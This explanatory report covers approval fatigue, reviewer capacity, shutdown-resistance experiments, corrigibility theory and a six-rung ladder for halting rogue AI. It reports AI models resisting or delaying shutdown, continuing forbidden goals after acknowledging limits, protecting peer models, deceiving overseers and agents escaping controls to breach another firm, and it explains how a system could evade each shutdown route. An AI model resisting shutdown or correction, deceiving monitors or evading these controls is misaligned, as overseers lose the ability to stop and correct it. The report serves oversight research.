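Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's actions before it takes them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

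The company was arguing for replacing human approval with its own classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so real users might do better. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with their overall rate of 13.6%. The commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch, so an assessor who used the overall rate would overstate the value of human review as a second layer.

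People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users may reject some plans more for taste than for safety, and most individual requests are probably harmless. Still, a reviewer may give more thought to one decision about a plan than to fifty decisions about its steps.

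Reviewing finished work is also difficult. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed 27.8% of these silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the work is sound.

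Knowledge of the subject appeared to help more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers resolved 57.1% of the silent defects and beginners 16.7%, though the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An assessor considering a reviewer's qualifications should therefore ask whether the reviewer could do the work themselves.

### Volume and speed

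Even a careful reviewer has only so many hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple test of whether proper review is possible:

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day and needs 3 minutes for each action. That is enough for 120 actions a day. If the agent takes 400, the reviewer can either leave 280 unchecked or spend 54 seconds on each.

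The expected number of missed errors a day is V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of actions a day, p is the chance that an action contains an error, and d is the chance that review detects it. Suppose that 1% of actions contain an error and that d falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when the reviewer has to hurry. Going from 120 to 400 actions a day then raises the number of missed errors from 0.12 to 2 a day. The number of errors caught also rises, from about 1.1 to 2 a day, so a manager who counts only those might conclude that review is working better. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

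Sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred, and argues that the second leads to a worse outcome because the reviewer starts approving everything. An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

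A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. The survey also cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An estimate of whether people will notice and act in time with such a system does not apply to an agent that works alone for hours.

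Longer runs also encourage people to do something else in the meantime. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when he needs to. This is a sensible way to work, but the time to notice a problem then depends on how often he looks. If he checks a session every 20 minutes and no alert calls him back sooner, a fault that starts at a random moment runs for 10 minutes on average before he could see it, and 20 at worst. At a thousand deletions a minute, he would lose 10,000 records on average and 20,000 at worst.

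Reviewers may also get worse over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems erodes the skills people need to oversee them. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less ready when it fails. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills in the underlying work. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so it does not establish how fast reviewers of AI agents decline. The possible decline is a good reason to measure reviewers' performance again every few months.

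Changes in the models may also make old estimates too optimistic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a finding from the Claude Mythos Preview system card that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users reasons to do less of it.

### Testing the estimate with drills

The best evidence that people can stop a system in time is a record of them stopping it when they did not expect to have to. Anthropic's experiment is a useful model. The testers did not know which behaviour the experimenters were measuring, and the experimenters changed only the text on the screen, so no dangerous command ran. A company could have an agent delete dummy records on a copy of its database and see whether the staff on duty intervene. It can tell staff that it runs drills without telling them when.

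The timing of a drill affects its result. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 50% of silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 9.1% when one correct task came in between. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from 11 tasks, but it suggests that a drill held the day after an incident, or an hour after an announcement, will make people look more alert than they usually are. Drills should also cover nights, weekends, new employees and the busiest hours.

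A drill needs realistic alarms. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the effect of every alert a fault could set off, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. For an AI agent, the drill should likewise simulate the cause of the failure as well as its main symptom. If a corrupted database would also trigger forty error messages and many customer complaints, the engineer in the drill should receive them.

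Drills should include some unusual but harmless behaviour, because otherwise staff who stop everything would get a perfect score despite causing constant disruption. People may also dismiss a real emergency as another drill. A company can reduce this risk by requiring staff to treat every alarm as real until they have given the order to stop.

The company should record when the fault began, when the alert appeared, when somebody looked at it, when they decided to act and when they gave the order. Suppose a fault begins at 02:00, the alert appears at 02:04, and an engineer opens it at 02:19 and gives the order at 02:33. The order came 33 minutes after the fault began, but a company that measured from when the engineer opened the alert would record 14. If an agent was deleting a thousand records a minute, the company would underestimate the loss by 19,000 records.

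The assessor needs the share of drills in which people acted early enough for the stop to take effect before the point of no return. An average response time is not enough, because a few very slow responses can cause most of the harm. If people acted in time in 18 drills out of 20, the observed rate is 90%, but the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 72%. Even with 20 successes out of 20, that lower bound would be only 86%.

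## Testing whether an AI system accepts being stopped or corrected

Even if an engineer orders a stop in time, the agent may not obey. Obedience did not matter at company A, where revoking the password would have worked however the agent responded. But many stops are only messages telling an agent to quit, and an agent with enough access could also interfere with a switch that is meant to work without its cooperation. A system shows shutdown resistance when it prevents or delays its own shutdown. The more often a system resists, the lower the probability q that a stop works in time.

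### Why a system might avoid shutdown

A system can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any survival instinct. Suppose an agent always picks the action it expects to remove the most duplicate records. Shutting it down halfway through would leave half of the duplicates in the database, so by its own measure, the agent does better to delay the shutdown than to accept it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The reasoning applies to almost any goal, which is why *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes resistance to shutdown as a predicted property of sufficiently goal-directed systems.

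Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that would accept shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He thinks this claim needs further assumptions about what agents value. He argues that an agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want, and compares it to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A request to stop also gives the agent information, because people are more likely to make one when continuing would do harm. The general argument for expecting resistance to shutdown leaves open how any particular agent will behave, so an assessor can treat it as a reason to test for resistance but cannot get a probability from it.

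### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple game between a person and a system to study whether the system would let the person switch it off. The system aims to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure whether a certain action would be good or bad for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the system off.

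Suppose a system's proposed action is worth +10 to the person overseeing it with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that switching the system off is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, they allow the action when it is good and switch the system off when it is bad. Deferring to them is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the system does best by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person never errs, the system never does worse by deferring than by acting at once or switching itself off, and it does strictly better whenever the action could turn out good or bad.

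People do err, of course. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that allows for this. If p is the probability that the action is good and e is the person's error rate, then in this example

value of deferring = p × (1 − e) × 10 − (1 − p) × e × 20.

The table shows what happens when the person errs 30% of the time and the system is 98% sure the action is good.

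| How sure the system is that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 0 | 9.8 | 6.7 |

If a system is 60% sure its action is right, deferring is still the best choice, even when the person is often wrong. If it is 98% sure, acting beats deferring to that same person, so the system has a reason to bypass the off switch. When the person errs 30% of the time, acting becomes the better choice once the system is about 82% sure. A system that is 98% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than about 4% of the time.

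A system has a reason to keep its off switch if it is uncertain about what people want and expects them to judge well. Sometimes, though, it should not defer to them. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

But the table assumes that the system's confidence is accurate. Suppose the system is 98% sure and the true probability is only 60%. It acts because it calculates an average result of 9.4 from acting and 6.7 from deferring. The real average from acting is −2, while deferring to the same fallible person would have averaged 1.8. Overconfidence removes the incentive to defer in the cases where the person's judgement is most useful.

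The game also assumes that the system is trying to benefit the person, that the person knows what the action is worth, and that the formula the system uses to value outcomes contains no mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the last assumption. In one of its examples, a programming error gives the system a 10% chance of having a reversed sign in that formula. In half of those cases, the system ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50, which adds an average loss of 2.5. No result in the game is worth more than 2, so the person expects to lose whatever they do. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to shut down on command, the person can expect to gain 0.9. The gain disappears if the faulty system can avoid the situations in which the command works.

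People mostly need an off switch when something has gone wrong with the system, so a stop that depends on the system's own judgement is least reliable when they need it most. The game suggests that tests should vary how confident the agent is and how competent the person giving the order seems, but it doesn't show how often a real agent would accept being stopped.

### Corrigibility

A system is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for goals that would make an agent accept a shutdown button. They set five requirements. The agent must have an incentive to shut down when people press the button, no incentive to stop them from pressing it, and no incentive to get it pressed. Any new agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Until people press the button, the agent must do its normal job.

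The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when people press the button, but choosing the size of the reward is difficult. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 to an agent and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. The agent could lower that chance to 10% by misleading people, or raise it to 90% by provoking them. Either action would reduce the value of finishing its work from 10 to 9.

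| Reward for shutting down | Leave people alone | Mislead them into not pressing | Provoke them into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

The agent leaves people alone only if the reward is close to the value of the work, here between 7.75 and 10.25. It does best by misleading people when the reward is 4 and by provoking them when it is 16. Soares and colleagues warn that it might provoke them by deliberately causing harm.

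Even a perfectly matched reward does not meet all five requirements. *Human Control* (2023) points out that an agent with such a reward may neglect equipment that it uses only for shutting down, or build other agents that disobey. No algorithm available by then met all five requirements in general, though one based on the same idea as the off-switch game met them in some toy problems.

Thorstad describes more recent work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid without preferring longer runs to shorter ones. The agents learned to do this almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up whatever it could have gained by working longer, and that this loss has no upper limit. A developer might reject this method of control because of that loss. Collecting coins on a grid is also very different from working in a company's database, so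 these results do not justify a higher q for any agent in use.

### Palisade's shutdown experiment

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. It gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would shut the machine down. Thorstad reports that the experimenters counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

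Without an instruction to accept shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. An order in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when the order was worded to apply even if shutdown interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the order took priority over "literally any other instruction".

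A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which supports newcomers to AI safety, repeated part of Palisade's experiment with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The instructions were to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 in Palisade's experiment. The replication's smaller sample leaves a range of 8% to 22%, so the two results are compatible.

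According to BlueDot's write-up, Palisade also saw more resistance when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This matters because companies usually put their rules for an agent in the system prompt. An assessor who has tested an order in only one place should not assume it works equally well in the other.

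Thorstad urges caution because the task involved no significant harm, the evidence comes from a single task in a single study, and the resistance that continued despite clear orders came largely from one model out of thirteen. He suggests that most of the results for the other twelve count against widespread resistance. However, he is concerned with catastrophes, and rating an ordinary agent requires less evidence. The experiment shows that an assessor cannot assume obedience when nobody has told the agent which of two conflicting instructions comes first, but it does not provide enough evidence to set q for a different task or a newer model.

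### Was the resistance just confusion?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argued that much of the resistance came from ambiguous instructions. The researchers rebuilt the maths task for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed the instructions step by step, running each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the task | Runs in which Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
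| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

With the clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in 500 runs each, and o4-mini did so again in 100 runs of the BlueDot replication. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a harmless look around before complying. The 16% failure rate in the second row therefore includes some runs that were not attempts at sabotage.

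According to Google DeepMind, the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and could not tell which mattered more. A drive to survive should have caused the most resistance when the model faced replacement, but compliance stayed at 100%. The team does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but concludes that the task is too sensitive to wording to measure one and is better evidence of accidents than of models pursuing their own agenda.

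Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes the group's finding that removing the ambiguity "often does not eliminate" resistance. When Google DeepMind tested Palisade's versions in its own set-up, they worked less well than DeepMind's instructions. Both teams found that clearer instructions help a great deal and that the exact wording matters.

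Google DeepMind's explanation is convincing for this task, but it changes a risk rating less than it might seem. An agent that keeps deleting records because it gives the job priority does the same damage as one that does so to preserve itself. The coffee argument also predicts this behavior, since it doesn't depend on a survival instinct. The cause matters for the remedy, because an operator can fix a goal in the instructions by writing better ones, but a prompt may not override a goal the model acquired in training. Neither team tested a goal of that second kind.

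Better instructions also have to anticipate the conflict. The wording that reached 100% explained how to comply, but the researchers added that explanation after reading transcripts of Gemini's failures. An operator has no such transcripts for an emergency that has not happened yet. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, an assessor can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. With no failures in 100 runs, that limit rises to about 3%. Both figures apply only to the same task and wording.

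### Results for 2026 models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that gives a better picture of recent models. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop at some point in each recording, and observed how a model responded. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six different requests, such as a direct order, a notice that the task was cancelled and a warning that the budget was nearly used up. The recordings came from two sets of standard programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents.

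An attacker might send an agent a request to stop, so agents have a good reason to ignore some of these requests. The team therefore gave the models a tool for checking whether a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. With this tool, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The team also ran a smaller set of tests without the tool. In another set, they planted an unauthorised request in a file or search result that the agent read while working, so the correct response was to carry on.

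| Model | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench, without check | Failed to stop, SWE-chat, with check | Stopped for a planted request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
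| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

When Anthropic's Fable 5 could check signatures, its rate of resisting stop requests on Terminal-Bench fell from 23% to 0%, and it stopped for only one planted request. Much of its apparent resistance may therefore have been sensible suspicion of requests it couldn't verify. Gemini 3.1 Pro was easy to stop, but an attacker could stop it nearly as easily as its owner could. A company that chose an agent only for obeying stop requests might pick one that strangers can halt, which is a serious fault if the agent runs something important.

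On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, so suspicion does not explain every failure. These cases make up less than 1% of all SWE-chat tests, but they are the clearest cases of resistance in the study. In a test outside SWE-chat, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was authentic and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted its finished work.

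Failure rates vary widely between types of request, which an average doesn't show. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of direct stop requests on SWE-chat, three times its average there, and Kimi failed to comply with 7.4% of requests that mentioned a production emergency. In response to one budget warning, which included an explicit instruction to stop, Kimi hurried to finish. An assessor should test the exact message the company would send in an emergency and use that result instead of the average.

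Failures are also easy to miss. In the tests without a signature check, 77% of the non-compliant responses neither refused nor asked for a delay; the agent kept working. A company that counts only explicit refusals would record 117 of those 502 failures. Its monitoring should check whether activity has ended.

These rates apply to one request to one agent. If a company runs twenty agents and each has an independent 1% chance of ignoring a stop request, the chance that all twenty stop is about 82%, and it falls to about 8% if each agent's chance of ignoring the request is 11.7%. Failures are unlikely to be independent if the agents use the same model and receive the same message, so a company might see none for months and then several at once. Sending the request again may not help much, because an agent that treated the first message as a forgery will probably treat an identical one the same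 way.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The tests covered only software work, and the models were pursuing goals from their instructions, not goals they had picked up in training. A model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would have scored perfectly. The experimenters also blocked the models' proposed commands and did not test whether a model that agreed to stop would stay stopped. The results can therefore help estimate how often an agent obeys a request to stop, but not how often the shutdown succeeds.

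If a company gives another AI model the job of stopping an agent, the assessor has to test that model as well. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which AI models act to protect other models from shutdown. The behaviour became more common when the models knew other models were in the scenario.

### CONTROLBENCH

In *Position* (May 2026), Li, Feng and Sun argue that a well-behaved system is not necessarily controllable. They want developers to test whether people can halt, override, redirect or restrict an agent while it runs, and they built a benchmark for this called CONTROLBENCH. It has 900 tasks in six categories of high-risk behaviour, such as gathering information about internal systems or evading company policy. Each task gives the agent an objective, a safety or control condition, and something it must not do.

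The team ran the tasks on agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 within OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. A run counted as a failure if the agent continued the unsafe or forbidden course despite the condition. The basic agent failed on 63% of the tasks. Two sets of added safeguards lowered the failure rate to 58% and 59%, or roughly 45 and 36 fewer failures in 900 tasks. On tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the agents failed at least 90% of the time, with or without safeguards.

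Li and colleagues found the clearest failures when control had to last over many steps. Agents often acknowledged a restriction, added some cautious language and then kept working towards the forbidden goal. Acknowledging a restriction is therefore poor evidence that an agent will obey it, which is consistent with the silent failures in the ShutdownMod tests.

The benchmark combines stop and override signals with policy conflicts and other restrictions, and the headline results do not separate them, so the 63% is not the rate at which agents ignore a stop signal. Giving usable help with a harmful request also counts as a failure, even if nobody tried to interrupt the agent. The team also chose the tasks to be difficult, using techniques that attackers use to get round a model's safeguards, so agents would fail far less often in ordinary work.

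This evidence does not justify setting q at 0.37 for an ordinary office agent. The results are more relevant to misuse or to an agent that reads hostile material. Even in those cases, they support only the narrower conclusion that an assessor should give these add-on safeguards little credit unless the company has tested them separately. The company could run the same tasks on its own agent and report the results for stop signals alone.

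### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in real use, so a test may overstate or understate its resistance to being stopped or corrected. In Google DeepMind's version of the maths task, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. The figure was 89% among the smaller number of failures that occurred despite an instruction to allow shutdown. If Gemini treated the shutdown as part of the puzzle, the test overstated its resistance to a real shutdown.

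A model might also obey because it suspects that someone is watching, and then the test understates resistance. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and obeys 99.9% of the time when it does, but only 95% of the time when it does not. The test will show a failure rate of

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%.

If the system never suspects a test in real use, its failure rate will be 5%, nearly five times the published figure. Running more tests of the same kind would make the published figure more precise without correcting it.

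Biyani and colleagues checked how recognisable their tests were by asking two other AI models to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The standard programming tasks averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. The SWE-chat tests averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to transcripts from real use. But the SWE-chat transcripts averaged only 0.43 before the stop request appeared, so the request made the sessions look much more like a test.

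This makes the SWE-chat results the better basis for a rating, at least for coding agents. But the judges' scores do not measure what the tested models suspected, and a model might notice clues that the judges missed. A company could reduce this problem by inserting stop requests into copies of its own agent's recent sessions.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *The Singapore Consensus* that tests of an AI system's values can give quite different results when researchers change only minor features of the experiment. The same happened in the shutdown tests, where one extra instruction moved Gemini's result from 7% to 84%. An assessor should therefore record the range of results from several versions of a test and use the worst realistic one until there is a reason to prefer another.

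### Whether correction changes the behaviour

Rating a risk as less severe because the system can be corrected requires evidence that retraining removes the fault, since otherwise the same harm can recur. The model may also resist the retraining. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EU's Code of Practice, which lists "resistance to goal modification" among the possible sources of loss of control.

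In theory, an AI system might resist correction for much the same reason it might resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent will usually achieve more of its current goal if it keeps that goal, so it has an incentive to stop its programmers from changing the goal. It might even behave as they wish until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Training would then appear to succeed, because developers can directly reward only what a model does, not its reasons for doing it.

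Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Biyani and colleagues, trained language models to be deceptive and found that the deception could persist through later safety training. The researchers introduced the deception deliberately, so their result shows that a fault can survive retraining, but not how often accidental faults do.

A model could also protect a goal that its developers would want it to keep. Suppose a model that values honesty expects training to reward an answer it believes is wrong. It might give that answer so that training does not weaken its honesty. The developers would see the answer they rewarded but could not tell that the model was protecting a goal. A model with a bad goal could do the same, so good behaviour during training does not prove that training has changed the model.

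A direct test of correction would measure the faulty behaviour before and after retraining, including in situations the training did not cover. Suppose an agent ignores 10% of stop requests. After retraining, it ignores 1% of requests like those in the training data but 6% of new ones, so the fault fell by 90% on familiar requests but only 40% on new ones. The assessor should use the 6% figure, because an emergency is unlikely to resemble the training data closely.

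The company should also repeat the measurement after each update to the model, and compare cases where the input suggests that the model is still in training with cases where it does not. A large difference in the results would suggest that the model had learned when to behave well but still had the fault. Until the company has these results, the assessor can give it credit for stopping the agent but should assume that the fault will recur when the agent restarts.

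## Checking whether a shutdown can be carried out

A stop order is useful only if someone can carry it out, which depends on who runs the system, where its copies are and what else would shut down with it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the options as a ladder with six rungs. Cutting electrical power is at the top because it is the least precise and most costly.

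### The six rungs

Colgan and colleagues supply the actors and the reasons for failure in the table. The times are only rough estimates.

| Rung | Who acts | How long it may take | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company using the system | Seconds to months | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Cutting network access and revoking credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes, for credentials that people know about | The system has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
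| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Under a minute to a few hours | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | Minutes if the operator agrees, much longer if a court has to order it | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Forcing network providers to disconnect the system | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and firms that rent out data centre space | As long as the slowest provider takes | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
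| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | No fast lawful route in the United States | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Monitoring comes first because the other steps cannot begin until someone knows there is a problem. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes how OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a sensible default because staff who are still unsure must pause the activity. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

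Other results are less encouraging. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had designed these attacks to be difficult, so they don't show how often monitoring misses an ordinary fault, but they do show why an assessor should estimate detection separately. If d is the chance that monitoring detects an incident in time, then

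q = d × (1 − chance that all the other rungs fail).

Suppose d is 0.5 and each of the other five rungs works 70% of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail together 0.24% of the time, and q is about 0.499. Making all five perfect would raise q only to 0.5.

The five rungs may not fail independently. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out. If a system blocked all five rungs in one incident out of ten, the chance that they all fail would be about 10%, rather than the 0.24% calculated by assuming independence.

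Revoking credentials is quick when people know which ones an agent has. Scribner describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, an agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials involved. But Colgan and colleagues say AI agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about. If company A's agent had created a second account for itself, revoking its original password would not have ended the deletions.

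Shutting down a model or a building is also easy in favourable conditions, as with OpenAI's 35-second halt. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND Corporation says a local cut-off is probably technically trivial because someone can unplug a cable. He calls a worldwide cut-off "an almost impossible thing to do".

Cutting a facility's network connection from outside is harder because many private companies have to cooperate. If ten providers each independently have a 95% chance of acting in time, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. A system can still run without a network connection, so disconnecting it does little if it controls equipment in the same building.

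Trying one shutdown method after another also takes time. Suppose a fault sets off an alert at once, and staff spend half an hour confirming it, half an hour revoking passwords and an hour and a half trying to get the developer to shut down the model. For the fault whose rate of harm doubles every six hours, the loss after these two and a half hours is about $29,000. If the model keeps running and a court takes another 24 hours to order the data centre to close, the loss grows to about $1.8 million. Applying to the court as soon as staff had confirmed the alert would have saved two hours and about $380,000.

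### Backup power and electricity law

Data centres have their own power supplies so that a grid failure won't stop them. Colgan and colleagues note that backup power kept data centres running on two recent occasions when they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centres in the United States, is an example.

In July 2024, a high-voltage line failed there and dozens of data centres disconnected from the grid at the same time, cutting demand by about 1.5 gigawatts within moments. PJ Media (2026) puts the number of data centres at about 70, and other accounts put it at 60. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled an electrical substation in Loudoun County. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing the state's environmental regulator, reports that the data centres served by the substation used backup power for several days.

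Cutting grid power matters mainly when the operator has already failed to shut the facility down. The same operator controls the generators, so an official's order to switch them off may fail too.

The US government has relied on data centres' ability to run without the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators and leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning, as Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. Some future data centres may have no grid connection to cut. Haq (2026) reports in *Clean energy’s role in the AI transformation* that by October developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres, though they may never build some of them.

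Suddenly disconnecting data centres can also damage the grid. After another line fault in Virginia, in February 2025, data centres switched to backup power, and PJ Media reports that the drop in demand would have severely damaged generators if the grid operator had not acted quickly. Disconnecting one building causes a much smaller drop, but stopping a system with copies in fifty buildings might require disconnecting many of them at once.

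The legal obstacles come before these technical ones. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in an emergency where software in one building harms people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the system could use the delay to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues therefore call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

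Their conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. They also say that cutting power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and order the power cut. Cutting power is therefore useful only in a fairly narrow range of cases, and an assessor should give it little or no credit in a US rating.

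### Hosted, licensed and open-weight models

How a developer supplies a model determines how many of the six rungs are available. With a hosted model, customers send requests to computers that the developer controls. With a licensed model, a customer runs a copy under contract on its own or rented machines. An open-weight model can run on anyone's machines.

| Rung | Hosted | Licensed | Open-weight |
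|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer and customer can both watch | Customer can watch; developer may see nothing | Only the person running the copy can watch |
| Access and credentials | Developer can close the account; customer can revoke the agent's passwords | Customer or its cloud provider can act | The person running the copy or their cloud provider can act |
| Model shutdown by the developer | Available | Removed, unless the developer kept remote control | Removed |
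| Facility shutdown | Available at data centres the developer can name | Available at the customer's data centre | Available only for copies that someone can find |
| Network and grid disconnection | Available in principle, with the problems above | The same, but outsiders may not know the location | Available only for copies that someone can find, and many may be abroad |

Licensing a model can leave its developer unable to shut it down, even when everyone involved is a known company. In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a firm adapts a model into a cyber agent under a licence that gives the developer no operational control over the agent. Developers could keep a remote shutdown function, but some customers would reject it because they chose a private copy to be independent of the developer.

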